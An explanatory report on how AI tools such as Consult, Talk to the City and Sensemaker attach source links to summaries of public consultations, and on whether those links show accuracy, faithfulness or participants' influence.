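# Source links in AI-written summaries of public deliberation: accuracy, faithfulness and evidence of influence

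## What a source link is and what it might prove

A source link points from a statement in a report to the words that a tool offers as the statement's source. Governments and organisers of citizens' assemblies now use language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarise what large numbers of people have told them. Several of the tools they use put source links in the summaries. A reader who clicks on "Residents want later buses", for example, sees a resident's own request for later buses.

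A source link does not prove that a resident's comment influenced the report, though it is easy to read it that way. Some linked comments did have an influence, but a link can be accurate in every respect that a reader can check even if the report would have read exactly the same without the comment. A missing link does not prove that a comment was ignored, though a resident may just as easily assume so.

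### From comments to a report

A consultation usually asks the public a few open questions and collects free-text answers. Assemblies and interviews produce transcripts. In this report, a *comment* is one participant's input, whether a written submission, a survey answer or a passage of a transcript.

Canada's consultation on its national AI strategy drew more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people, and officials processed them with several language models and some human review, according to Mahajan's *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (2026).

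British civil servants have usually read, grouped and counted such answers by hand, which often takes a team many months. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) built a tool to take over the first round of sorting, and DSIT's *Consult* (2025), the tool's public record, describes the steps. The model labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal, then lists the topics raised in each batch of responses. Further steps merge near-duplicate topics into one shorter list and reword them neutrally. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the list might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". Finally, the model returns to each response, marks which topics it touches on and gives a reason. Consult stops there, and civil servants write the report. Other tools, including Sensemaker from Google's Jigsaw unit, also have the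 model write the summary.

Consult is attractive because it is fast. It sorted over 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the result, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Departments now join a waiting list, and the sign-up page, the UK government's *Consult* (2026), lists 2027 as the date for full rollout.

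The California Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* describes how staff organized 2,477 comments from 1,469 state employees on making government more efficient. They first had a model extract the problems and solutions from each comment, hoping to count the most common solutions, but the comments were too long and layered for that. Researchers then sorted a random sample by hand and drew up categories, which the model applied to the rest. This produced a browsable collection under 10 themes and 65 subthemes. When the model could not place a comment, it sometimes gave it all 65 subthemes, so staff added detail to the instructions and labelled the last odd cases themselves.

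A comment can be mishandled at any of these steps. It can be placed under the wrong topic, or the one point that made it different can be lost when topics are merged. Where a model also writes the prose, it selects again what to keep.

### Why organisers attach links

Participants don't see this sorting, only a report that purports to be what they said. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, warn against giving an assembly's transcripts to a language model and presenting the summary back to the group as "what you said". They quote a practitioner who fears a "layer of plastic wrap" between participants and the realness of the encounter. DSIT records a partly legal concern about how to use AI while making sure that all responses are "appropriately read and considered".

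Links are one answer, and tool makers have offered them for some years. Planetizen's *Using AI to Analyze Public Comments* (2024) relays a typical promise from the software company CitizenLab that users could trace every AI-generated statement to an original community input. Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation* gives a narrower purpose for Sensemaker's citations, which is to let readers check the underlying text and vote counts. The AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* for Talk to the City, a tool that builds its reports around quotes from participants, gives the aim as clear summaries that let readers zoom in on individual views.

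Others want a link to do more than let readers check a sentence. Beth Simone Noveck, who teaches public servants how to consult the public, argues in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026) that people must be able to trace a summary to the evidence behind it, and that those it represents must be able to contest it. People Powered's guide for organisers, *Using AI after a participatory process finishes*, suggests "contribution tracking", in which AI would show participants how their own contributions appeared in the results, but lists it among ideas that still have too few examples. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (2026) describes BCause, a platform that ties each supporting claim to a transcript passage, and presents the platform's map of the arguments as showing how the community's understanding emerged from individual contributions.

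"Emerged from" is a claim about causes. A link can reliably show that a comment agrees with a sentence without showing where the sentence came from.

### A high street without cars

In a hypothetical example, a town council asks residents whether to close the high street to cars, and six people take part.

| Participant | Input | Source link in the report |
|---|---|---|
| A | Asks for later buses | Yes |
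| B | Asks for later buses | No |
| C | Asks for later buses | No |
| D | Opposes the closure because of deliveries | No |
| E | Worries about disabled parking | Yes |
| F | Writes nothing, but votes in agreement with E's comment | No |

The council's tool summarises a theme, meaning a view such as "buses should run later", if at least two comments express it, or if one comment expresses it and has an agreeing vote. The finished report has two sentences: "Residents want later buses" [A] and "Some worry about disabled parking" [E]. Real tools seldom have a rule this clear, because a language model makes many of the choices without a fixed threshold. The example uses a clear rule so that anyone can work out what the tool would have done with different input.

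Many tools put a layer of claims or quotes between the comments and the report. A *claim* is a short statement, written by the model, of a view found in one or more comments, such as "The last bus should leave later". A *quote* is a run of words copied from a comment. A source link can start from a claim or from a sentence of the report, and it can lead to a whole comment or to a quote. Researchers more often call such a link a "citation". *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as a connection between a statement and a document that supports it; in a consultation, the document is a comment. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) uses "citation" only for explicit markers and "attribution" more broadly for connecting a text to its sources.

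Links also differ in how finely they divide the report. A link for the whole report gives access to all the comments. A link for a topic lets a reader open "Buses" and find A, B and C together. A link for a sentence is the bracketed [A] in the council's report. If the tool had combined its two sentences into one, it could still link each half separately, with A for the buses and E for the parking. Whether B "has a link" therefore depends partly on how the designers set up the page, because B would appear under the topic but does not appear beside the sentence.

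A link can also point to a whole document or to a short passage within it. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, argue for linking to the shortest passages that together support everything in a sentence, because a reader sent to a whole document has to search for the relevant line. But a short quote can leave out important context. If E had gone on to write that a few marked bays would settle the matter, a link to only the words "disabled parking" would hide that.

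### Three ways to make a link

A tool can extract quotes first and write the report from them. In Slobodkin and colleagues' method, the model selects passages, groups them by planned sentence and writes each sentence from its group. The selected passages then serve as the source links.

A tool can have the model cite sources as it writes. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) describes this as producing text and citation markers in a single pass, with the model choosing each marker based on what it has written so far and any evidence it has retrieved.

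Or a tool can attach sources after the model has drafted the text. A second pass goes through the draft and the available comments to add or check links.

Any of these could have produced "Residents want later buses" [A], and a reader of the council's report could not tell which one did. But each leaves a different record. If the tool extracted quotes first, the link at least identifies material used to write the sentence. If the model cited while writing, the link is closer to the model's own account of its sources. Wallat and colleagues class such citations with other explanations that models give of themselves, which may be true but are not guaranteed to be. They call sources attached afterwards unfaithful by design, because the search for a source begins after the sentence is written. A's comment may well have influenced the sentence in that case too, but the link doesn't record that.

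### Four questions about a link

**Quote fidelity** means that the linked words appear in the record as quoted and come from the person named. A quote fails this test if the model has tidied up a participant's wording or attributed it to someone else. Anyone with access to the original comments can verify both.

**Does it support the sentence?** A link *supports* a sentence if the linked words, read in context, confirm what the sentence says. Many papers call this citation correctness. Assessing it takes judgement, even in the small high street example. A's comment shows that one resident wants later buses, but the sentence says "residents". The sentence is true because B and C asked for the same thing, but the link to A's comment is not enough to show that.

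**Did the source shape the sentence?** Wallat and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful citation. The document must be among those the model retrieved, it must support the statement, and it must have had a causal effect on the statement. In their example, a model is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then found a document that agreed, and the citation would look the same in both cases. They call the second case *post-rationalisation*.

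Their example comes from question answering, the setting for much of the research on citation. In a consultation, a model may have learned from its training that plans to close streets tend to bring complaints about disabled parking, even though it can't have learned what six residents of a particular town would write. It could write the sentence about disabled parking from that general pattern and then find E's comment to cite. In a consultation, a link can also be unfaithful because the sentence came from other participants. The model might write the bus sentence from B's and C's comments but cite A, whose wording fit best.

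Faithfulness concerns one link and one sentence, but participants usually want to know whether taking part changed anything. A participant's *influence* is the difference between the report and the one the tool would have written without their input. If R is the report made from everyone's input and R(−A) is the report made with A's input left out, A's influence is the difference between R and R(−A). That difference might be a missing sentence, a changed word or nothing at all, and for the high street the rule is enough to work it out. A link appears in only one report, but the definition always needs two. It also applies to people who have no link, including F, who has no comment to link to.

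*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a design that distinguishes citations from causal influence. For each clause of a statement, the system would store the inputs that contributed to it, with weights. The weights would combine similarity of meaning, the number of explicit citations, notes from facilitators, and estimates of causal influence from "knockout tests", which remove an input to see what changes. Readers could look up the inputs behind a clause or the clauses that an input contributed to.

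**People without a link may still be covered by the report.** Four of the six residents have no link, for different reasons. B and C can read their own request in the report, next to somebody else's name. F's vote met the condition for mentioning disabled parking. D's objection appears nowhere. *Coverage* is how much of what participants said is reflected in the report, with or without links, and by that measure the report covers B and C but not D. Mahajan makes the same distinction for consultations in general, between auditing what comes out of an AI system and auditing what happened to the input, since every claim in a summary can trace back to at least one participant while whole groups of participants are missing from it. A comment can also be missing for different reasons. The council's tool processed D's comment, then dropped it under the rule because nobody else mentioned deliveries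 and nobody voted for the comment. If a fault in the upload had lost the comment before the tool ran, D would see the same two sentences and the same two links.

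## Talk to the City: claims built from exact quotes

Talk to the City turns a table of comments into a web page of claims, with participants' own words under each claim. The AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit research lab, began designing it in February 2023. The tool is meant for leaders of unions, government agencies and similar bodies who want to ask an open question without choosing the topics of the answers in advance. The Future of Life Institute's grant page *AI Objectives Institute* (2023) lists a recommended $500,000 for this tool and a second project.

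An organiser uploads a spreadsheet. The README for the AI Objectives Institute's *Talk to the City* shows three columns: a row number, a name for the participant or interview, and the comment. Comments can be survey answers, interview transcripts, social media posts or statements from Polis, a platform where people vote on one another's short statements. The organiser can also edit the prompts, which instruct the model at each step. The tool returns a report that divides topics into subtopics, lists claims under each subtopic and quotes under each claim, and charts how many people discussed what. In 2024, processing a hundred paragraph-long answers usually cost less than $10.

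The institute has rebuilt the tool more than once. Two of its developers, Turan and McKenzie (2024), set out four steps in *How can AI be used to inform policymaking?* and ran them on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The process card from a month earlier gives a different order, in which the model extracts opinions first and then groups them, as it did in the 2023 version. By September 2025, the README showed reorganised software, with a separate server for the model's work, and still described a nested tree of topics and subtopics. It doesn't list the steps or the prompts, which may have changed, so the description below covers the tool as it stood in mid-2024.

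### From a comment to a claim

The model first reads all the comments together and returns a list of topics and subtopics. The list contains no quotes or names, so it doesn't show which comments influenced it. In the high street example, D's complaint about deliveries might lead the model to create a subtopic called "Access for vehicles", and E's worry about disabled parking might then be placed there. D's comment would have changed how the report presents E's view, but no link would record that influence.

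Organisers can suggest themes and limit the number of topics. The institute found that the limits mattered with Taiwan's AI Assembly, a series of five workshops in 2023 with more than 400 participants. The model filled one topic with ten subtopics, the most that the settings allowed, including "Workshop and Discussion" and "Workshop Experience". A shorter list would have been easier to skim, but Turan and McKenzie found that when a discussion ranges widely, a short list often makes the model group ideas that only partly overlap. The model also found topics that ran through several workshops, such as "Society and Culture", which was not the official subject of any of the five.

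With the list made, the model goes through the comments one at a time. From each comment it writes what it takes to be the key claims, files each claim under a subtopic and keeps the underlying text with it. If the council had put its residents' comments through Talk to the City, A's might have gone like this:

| Stage | What the tool holds |
|---|---|
| Input table | Row 1, A: "I finish at the hospital at eleven and the last bus has gone by then. It should leave later." |
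| Topic list | "Transport", with a subtopic "Evening buses" |
| Claim extraction | Claim: "The last bus should leave later". Quote: "the last bus has gone by then" |
| Merging | Claim: "Evening bus services should run later", with quotes from A, B and C |
| Published report | The merged claim under "Evening buses", with all three quotes available to readers |

Working comment by comment helps anyone who wants to rely on the links. *Finding cruxes in T3C*, a technical report on a later addition to the tool, describes sending each row of comments to the model in a separate call. The software can therefore take the speaker's name from the table instead of relying on the model to identify who spoke.

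A link from a freshly extracted claim to its comment is also fairly good evidence that the comment helped to produce the claim. When the model writes "The last bus should leave later", A's comment is the only one it has been given. The claim may also draw on the model's training and on the topic list, which everyone's comments helped to produce. But the model could take a point from B and cite A for it only through the topic list.

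Anything the model doesn't turn into a claim or a quote is lost at this step, including A's hospital shift, which was the reason for the request. A more serious omission occurred in Heal Michigan, a report the institute built with the non-profit Silent Cry from interviews with 12 people, ten of them formerly incarcerated. One interviewee had left prison, failed to find housing and moved into an abandoned house because it felt safest. She repaired it over the years, and eventually the owner signed it over to her. Every version of the report left this story out of the quotes supporting better access to housing. Turan and McKenzie concluded that the model was better at finding broad themes than at picking out specific, interesting details. Organisers can ask for longer quotes, which would probably have saved A's hospital shift but wouldn't help with a story the model never selects.

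### What merging does to a link

The model next compares the claims within each subtopic, merges those it classes as equivalent and pools their supporting quotes, so one claim can have many quotes. The council's report linked the bus sentence to A alone. Talk to the City would improve on this for B and C by showing all three people's quotes under the claim, and a reader could see that more than one person made the request.

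The merger makes the link weaker evidence of influence, however. A's quote under the merged claim shows that A's comment yielded a claim that the model judged equivalent to the others. It doesn't show that A's comment affected the final wording. "Evening bus services should run later" might be the claim that the model first wrote for B, or a compromise between all three, and it might match nothing that any resident wrote. Without A's comment, B's and C's would probably have been enough to put the same claim in the report. Turan and McKenzie describe how the text is pooled but not what happens to the separate claims. Readers would need those claims to see what the merger changed.

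One version of the Taiwan report claimed that technology may reduce the number of times caregivers visit the hospital. Turan and McKenzie list two of the remarks behind this claim. One speaker asked whether smart wheelchairs would mean fewer hospital trips for patients, and another asked whether technology would mean fewer people accompanying patients there. The report combined a question about how often patients go with one about whether they go alone, and turned both into a cautious prediction. Readers could not have known this from the claim alone, which is a good argument for showing them the remarks.

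Organisers can change the prompt to control how readily the model merges claims. Merging too little leaves near-duplicates in the report, while merging too much groups together people who disagree about something that matters to them. According to the process card, up to 10 per cent of extracted opinions were redundant or in the wrong topic.

Merging also affects what readers see first. In its last step, the software sorts topics by number of claims, and *Finding cruxes in T3C* says claims are also sorted by frequency, with the most widely shared ideas at the top. If the model doesn't recognize "later buses" and "a longer evening timetable" as the same request, the request appears as two smaller claims and may appear lower on the page. Counting claims also gives long-winded participants an advantage. In Michigan, the number of claims per interviewee ranged from 30 to 79.

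None of the four steps removes a claim because only one person made it. The council's two-comment rule eliminated D's objection about deliveries, but a Talk to the City report would probably include it, some way down. If it were absent, the model would have skipped it, merged it into something else, or never received it.

### Does anything check that a quote is exact?

*Finding cruxes in T3C* describes the tool's claims as "grounded in exact source quotes". One way to get exact quotes is to prompt the model to copy the participant's words exactly. It will usually do so, but it generates the quote word by word and can correct the grammar or drop a "not". A more reliable way is to use ordinary code to search for the quote in the comment it supposedly came from and reject it if there is no match. The search takes little compute and doesn't depend on the model copying accurately.

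The process card describes a separate prompt for each step. Neither it nor Turan and McKenzie mention a search of this kind. By both accounts, whether a quote is exact depends on the prompt, which the organiser can rewrite. The model also merges claims and pools their text. Merging can't alter the quotes if the software moves them by row number, but the model could introduce new errors if it copies them out again.

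The institute's published error rates don't measure whether quotes match the transcript. The 10 per cent in the process card covers duplicates and misfiled opinions. The people interviewed in Michigan reviewed their own claims and flagged about 5 per cent, but they were judging whether the claims were accurate and belonged in the report.

A search would also compare the quote only with the table. For interviews, the institute generated transcripts with OpenAI's Whisper, a speech recognition model, so a quote can match the transcript and still differ from what the person said. It is less clear what text Talk to the City received from the Taiwan workshops. Turan and McKenzie describe the tool as analysing discussion transcripts, but in their outline of the process, GPT-4 transcribes, summarises and classifies the speech before Talk to the City receives some 2,000 "opinions". If those opinions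 were summaries, an exact quote from one would be in GPT-4's words rather than a participant's.

Translation raises the same difficulty. An early product page, AI Objectives Institute's *Talk to the City*, presents a report on a Taiwanese consultation that people can read in English or Mandarin. Any quote from a participant is therefore a translation in at least one of the two languages.

### A statement written to divide people

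Sorting by frequency shows what many people said. It is less useful for finding where they disagree, so the institute added an optional step that looks for "cruxes", statements that would split participants into two camps.

For each subtopic, the model receives a description of the topic and the list of claims, each preceded by a participant's name. The prompt instructs it to write a new statement that would best divide these people, list who would agree and who would disagree, and explain its reasoning. The participants never see the statement or vote on it. The model infers their answers from the claims it wrote earlier rather than from the participants' own words.

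In the high street example, the tool has the claim "Closing the street would make deliveries harder" from D and "Disabled people need parking near the shops" from E. The model might write "The high street should stay open to vehicles" and put both residents under "agree". D does oppose the closure, but E might be happy with it if the council marked out a few parking bays. A reader who sees E's name under "agree" could easily take it for a vote, though E has never expressed a view on whether to close the street.

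The prompt encourages this because it calls for two groups. The model can leave a name out of both, but the prompt doesn't tell it to leave out people who haven't taken a position. The names are also less reliable than in claim extraction, where the software can copy a name from the row it has just sent, because here the model returns the lists of names itself.

The tool then compares the cruxes in pairs. A speaker scores 0 for a pair if the model has classified them as agreeing with both statements or disagreeing with both, 1 if they agree with one and disagree with the other, and 0.5 if their view on either is unknown. High totals are supposed to mark the pairs on which opinions diverge most.

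The scoring has some odd results. If ten residents all agree that buses should run later and all disagree that the high street should close, each scores 1 and the pair of statements gets the maximum of 10, even though the residents are unanimous on both. If ten residents have said nothing about either statement, the pair scores 5, the same as if five had agreed with one statement and disagreed with the other while the other five gave the same answer to both. A second, practical problem is that some of the less popular subtopics had no more than two speakers, according to *Finding cruxes in T3C*.

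The institute tried the step on published essays about the future of AI, by up to ten authors or groups of authors, with some surprising results. The model predicted that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Katja Grace, who are usually on the same side of the debate, would disagree about some statements. It found no disagreement between Marc Andreessen and Vitalik Buterin, although Buterin is more cautious. Tracing one of Grace's assignments back through the claim to its quote showed that the quote described a view she had attributed to other people. A crux without a trail of quotes would be very hard to check. The lists of names are the model's predictions until an organiser asks the participants about the statement, but a crux may still be useful as a prompt for discussion.

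### What readers could click on

The tool's early deployments offered readers quite different things. In Recursive Public, a 2023 pilot with funding from OpenAI, the British think tank Chatham House, the Taiwanese civic technology community vTaiwan and the institute asked around a thousand people about priorities for governing AI. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports that the international group's discussion on Polis produced 389 statements. For its map, the team kept the 250 statements on which more than five people had voted and at least three quarters of those voters had given the same answer, whether "agree" or "disagree".

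Talk to the City worked differently then. A model extracted the arguments from the statements, and the software converted each argument into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. It used the embeddings to place similar arguments close together on a two-dimensional map and group them into clusters. Models could label the clusters automatically, but for this report an analyst characterised all nine by hand. Devine and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts might legitimately have read them differently. Readers could zoom in on a cluster in the online map and filter the arguments by level of consensus.

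It is unusually clear why the 139 statements are missing from the map. A participant whose statement was left out could look up the votes and see that too few people had voted on it or that the voters were too divided. The rule excluded the statements on which people split most evenly, so the map showed more agreement than the full discussion did. But the people who ran the pilot chose the rule and published it, so nobody had to guess why a model had left a statement out.

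In Heal Michigan, readers could watch a clip from the interview alongside each claim. Viewers who didn't know the community said the clips helped them more than reading the same passages in a transcript. One interviewee said that he felt recognised when he saw his own video in the report, and that it was emotional. Clips also avoid transcription errors, since viewers hear what the person said, although someone still has to choose where each clip starts and stops.

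A later version, "Turbo", let anyone with a web browser view a chart of the topics, a sidebar and the claims. Clicking on a claim opened a panel, to which the organiser could add a button for reporting errors. According to the *tttc-turbo documentation*, readers would be able to mark a claim as inaccurate, in the wrong category or not belonging to the data, but only the last option worked at the time. Choosing it hid the claim the next time the page loaded. Hiding a merged claim would presumably also hide the quotes of everyone who had made the point, including people who thought the claim was fine.

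These reports are hard to compare because organisers can change the prompts for each one. A reader who wants to know why a quote is so short, or why two views share a claim, needs the settings as well as the links. A separate account of the method can include those settings. The POPVOX Foundation, an American non-profit, published a method account in 2026 with Departure Dialogues, a project that used AI to help synthesise what 50 former federal employees wanted Congress to know. Nextgov's *Inside the effort to connect Congress with the feds enacting its policies* (2026) doesn't name the software, but reports that the foundation published the account because it hopes Congress will copy the process.

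## Sensemaker and other tools that cite while writing or afterwards

Jigsaw built Sensemaker for conversations in which participants submit short statements and vote on one another's, whereas Talk to the City has no votes. Sensemaker uses the votes to select statements for the passages that have citations, so whether a participant's statement is linked depends on how others voted as well as on what the participant wrote.

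Jigsaw has since moved to a different design. The version with sentence citations is 1.0.0, which was current in the first half of 2025.

### Sorting the statements

The model first reads the statements and lists the topics, with subtopics if the organiser wants them. Organisers can also supply their own list. The model then assigns each statement to one or more topics, working in batches. The software requires answers in a fixed format and retries any assignment that fails. This prevents garbled answers, but the model could still give a wrong answer in the required format, such as filing D's complaint about deliveries under "Buses".

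A mistake here affects the links, because the later steps work within one subtopic at a time. If the model files E's statement about disabled parking only under "Health", the passage on parking will not cite it, no matter how many people voted for it.

Sorting also produces the percentages in the report's overview, which are easy to misread. In Jigsaw's example, "Arts and Culture (17%)" means that 17 per cent of the statements were about arts and culture, not that 17 per cent of the people raised the subject. The figures add up to more than 100 per cent because one statement can count towards several topics.

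### Votes choose what the model summarises

For each subtopic, the report describes up to five themes, followed by two passages headed "common ground" and "differences of opinion". The model writes the themes from the text of all the statements in the subtopic, without using the votes. For the other two passages, the software uses only the counts of "agree", "disagree" and "pass" to pick the statements with the clearest signal of agreement or division. The model then summarises them.

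Jigsaw excludes statements with fewer than 20 votes from the sample because two votes in favour might otherwise be mistaken for broad support, when more voting could have shown the opposite.

With six participants, no statement about the high street could reach 20 votes. Suppose instead that a few hundred residents had taken part and three of the statements had these totals:

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Pass | Likely treatment |
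|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The last bus should leave later" | 150 | 10 | 5 | Candidate for common ground |
| D: "Shops need deliveries by van" | 19 | 0 | 0 | Left out, too few votes |
| E: "Disabled people need parking near the shops" | 70 | 65 | 10 | Candidate for differences of opinion |

All 19 people who voted on D's statement agreed with it, but it is left out because a statement needs 20 votes to be eligible. Even a vote against it would count towards the 20. F, who writes nothing, could cast the missing vote and so have more influence on the report than many people who wrote statements. The only trace of F's vote would be a total of 20 instead of 19.

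D can at least find out what happened by looking at the vote table. For a statement with 40 votes that lost its place to others with clearer signals, D would have to redo the ranking. Timing probably matters too, because a statement submitted on the last day has little time to collect votes.

Selecting statements by votes alone has the drawback of ignoring what they mean. Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, studied Polis, the voting platform whose data Sensemaker was designed to read. Polis finds "consensus" from voting patterns alone. The leader of a Dutch civic association told Connor that his group had stopped using Polis after one experiment because it reported consensus among statements with "no substantive connections" between them.

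Sensemaker reduces this problem by sorting statements into subtopics first, but the model still has to summarize a few popular statements in prose. If residents vote heavily for later buses and for a shelter at the market stop, the model may write that they want "a town that works without a car" and cite both statements. The links would lead to statements that residents supported, but residents never voted on the broader claim.

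The software also labels each subtopic from "high" to "low" agreement. It counts the statements that qualify as common ground, adjusts for the size of the subtopic and compares the result with the other subtopics. Because the label is relative, a town that agreed about nearly everything could still have a subtopic marked "low".

### How a citation gets into the text

Sensemaker stores a summary as a series of parts. According to Jigsaw's *Interface SummaryContent*, a page of the code's documentation, each part has text and, optionally, a list of comment ID numbers. The software turns those numbers into citation markers when it prints the summary. In the web version, a reader who hovers over a marker sees the original comment and its votes.

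Citing statements by number is a good way to keep quotes exact. The summary is stored with the comments, so the software can look up each statement and the model never has to copy it out. The model could still cite the wrong number, but the reader would then see a real statement that doesn't fit the sentence, which is easier to notice than a subtly altered quote.

Jigsaw describes what the markers mean in two ways. The page on stored summaries calls the listed comments "representative" of the text, while the general documentation says citations show "which statements the LLM referenced". Only the second is a claim about what the model did. If participants A, B and C all asked for later buses, any of their statements could represent the sentence "Residents want later buses", even if the model used only one of them.

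The storage format allows the statement numbers to mean either of two things. A model could return the numbers along with its sentence, in which case the sources are self-reported. Or ordinary code could attach the number of every statement in the sample, which would reliably record the statements given to the model for that passage, but not which of them influenced which sentence.

A citation in an agreement passage is some evidence that the cited statement influenced the summary. The model writes these passages from a sample of statements chosen by votes, so a statement cited there was very probably part of its input. Anyone with the vote table can work out whether the statement would still have been in the sample with fewer votes. How the model used the statement is less certain, since a model can write from one statement and cite another.

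### Where the links stop

The links cover less of the report than a reader might expect.

| Part of the report | What it is made from | Citations described? |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | The themes, plus a summary of each topic that readers don't see | No |
| Top five subtopics | Statements in the five subtopics with the most statements | No |
| Themes | The text of all statements in the subtopic | No |
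| Common ground | A sample of statements, chosen by votes | Yes |
| Differences of opinion | A sample of statements, chosen by votes | Yes |

Elsewhere in the code's documentation, Jigsaw says more broadly that any part of a summary containing a claim should be grounded in representative comments, and it exempts only connecting text such as ", and also". Themes and overviews contain claims, so by this rule they should have citations too. But Jigsaw's description of the finished report mentions citations only for the two agreement passages, so a reader can't assume that other parts have them.

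The overview is the hardest part to trace, though a councillor who is short of time will probably read little else. The model writes it from other summaries, some of which are never published. Jigsaw notes that the overview doesn't refer to the agreement passages, so the passages with citations don't help in tracing its sentences. For example, "Residents are concerned about access to the town centre" might come from a theme about parking, which might be based on E's statement, or from an unpublished summary that combined E's point with D's point about deliveries.

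D's statement, with its 19 votes, might still appear in the themes, because the model writes them from every statement in the subtopic. D would then have influenced the report without getting a link.

Sensemaker's summaries are less likely to include citations when a consultation has no votes. In the README for this version, Jigsaw (2024) tells organisers who have no vote data to enter zeros. No statement can then reach the 20 votes needed to qualify for the agreement passages, which are the only parts for which Jigsaw describes citations. A council that ran emailed submissions through Sensemaker in this way could easily end up with a readable summary that has no source links.

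### What Jigsaw tested

Jigsaw checked the model's summaries for invented content by hand and with "autoraters", prompts that have a model grade the output. It published the code for the automatic checks but not how often either method found a problem. Jigsaw wrote in the documentation that results would follow on the same page, but neither that page nor the README for the newer version gives an error rate.

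For topics and sorting, Jigsaw used methods based on the silhouette coefficient, a standard measure of how well items fall into groups. If *a* is an item's average distance from the other items in its own group, and *b* is its average distance from those in the nearest other group, its score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*). A score near 1 means that the item is much closer to its own group than to any other, and a score below 0 means that it is closer to another group. The measure is useful for checking that groups are compact and distinct, but such groups can still have misleading names or separate two views that residents see as one.

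When Jigsaw ran the tool repeatedly, comments went into the same topic or topics about 90 per cent of the time. At that rate, about 100 of every 1,000 statements would be sorted differently on another run with the same input. If E's statement were among them, E might be cited in one report and left out of the next. The figure measures stability rather than accuracy, since a tool can put a statement in the wrong topic every time.

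Jigsaw supplied a small program for testing consistency. It reruns the summary several times and saves all the versions in one file. An organiser could use it to see which citations recur from run to run.

### Bowling Green

Sensemaker's best-known use was in Bowling Green, Kentucky, whose county expects its population to double in 25 years. From 14 February to 17 March 2025, residents submitted ideas for the area's future on Polis and voted on each other's. Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation* reports nearly 8,000 participants, thousands of ideas and more than a million votes. The local firm Innovation Engine ran the consultation, and the design studio Polygraph used Sensemaker to produce an interactive public report.

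Polis suits source links unusually well. Connor notes that it limits comments to 140 characters and doesn't allow replies. The whole comment fits in the box that appears on hovering, so the tool doesn't have to cut a quote from it and risk leaving out the next sentence. But participants have little room to give reasons. A could ask for later buses but would struggle to mention the hospital shift as well.

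Voting was also by far the most common way to take part. Eight thousand people cast a million votes, about 125 each. For residents who only voted, the report could show their contribution only as part of a total.

Jigsaw surveyed local leaders afterwards. Ninety per cent said they understood better what the community wanted, and they estimated that the report had saved them an average of 28 days of sifting through responses. These are good reasons for a county to use the tool, but the leaders were guessing how long work they hadn't done would have taken, and those who hadn't read the thousands of ideas themselves couldn't tell whether the report had left something out.

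### From residents' statements to AI-written propositions

Jigsaw ran its next large project, We the People, with the Napolitan Institute, an American polling organisation. This time, participants voted on propositions that a model had written from everyone's long answers to questions. The first conversation, on freedom and equality, involved more than 2,400 people and produced over 1.6 million words, according to the Napolitan Institute (2025). That is more than 600 words per person, so a participant's whole contribution no longer fits in a box on a web page, and a person or a program has to choose an extract.

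By 2026, Jigsaw had rebuilt its public code around this kind of material. Its README describes a process in which the model finds topics, identifies the opinions in each and extracts quotes from people's answers. The model then summarises the quotes for each opinion, combines those summaries into a topic summary, and writes the overview from the topic summaries.

Readers of the resulting web page see sample quotes under each opinion. The README describes no citations attached to sentences. This design is closer to Talk to the City's and has some of the same strengths, because a reader can compare several people's words with the opinion they were filed under. Organisers can also check what came before and after a quote, because their files keep each participant's ID, full answer, quote, topic and opinion together. They can skip the extraction and use complete answers instead.

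The order of the quotes is a new source of confusion. Before the page is published, software scores each quote for qualities such as reasoning, curiosity and personal stories, and by default the page shows the highest scorers first. A's "I finish at the hospital at eleven and the last bus has gone by then" would probably appear above B's "later buses please", though both would have gone into the summary. A's higher position is evidence that A wrote well, but it doesn't show whose comment did more to shape the summary.

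Between the quotes and the topic summary, the software also produces summaries of individual opinions, which readers don't normally see. It saves these in a separate file, which Jigsaw recommends for debugging or for building a more detailed page. If an organiser published that file, readers could check each step from quote to opinion to topic. Organisers can also hide whole topics or opinions from the page, and Jigsaw notes that final reports often exclude answers the model filed under "Other".

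The propositions are even harder to trace. According to the README, a model drafts them and then runs a "simulated jury", predicting from people's earlier answers whether they would agree. The software ranks the drafts by these predictions to find the ones likely to win broad support. Talk to the City's cruxes also rely on guesses about what participants think, but its process ends there, whereas real participants in We the People went on to vote.

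Power 107's *AI polling* reports that one of the AI-written statements began "The law should apply to everyone in the same way". A statement like this has a vote tally but no participant as its author, whereas in Bowling Green a participant had written the statement that others voted on, so the link led to both. The votes are good evidence that people endorse the wording, probably better than any set of quotes, but they would be the same whether the model had drawn on 500 answers, on one, or on the many similar sentences in its training data. Participants can feel well represented by such a statement even if no one can tell whose answers it came from.

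A simulated jury can also remove a point before anyone votes on it. If the model drafted a proposition from D's answer about deliveries and then predicted that few people would agree, D would see neither the draft nor the prediction.

Jigsaw no longer actively maintains the code and presents it as inspiration for other projects. Some have built on it, including Cosla, which publishes a version that can run on models from OpenAI and Mistral as well as Google's. Jigsaw had warned that performance may vary with the choice of model, so its figure of 90 per cent may not hold for versions like Cosla's.

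### Forage searches before it writes

Sensemaker produces one report for everyone, whereas Forage produces a new answer for each question. The *Forage* page from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Center for Constructive Communication describes a search engine for recorded community conversations. A user types a question in ordinary language and gets back relevant excerpts and a written analysis that cites them.

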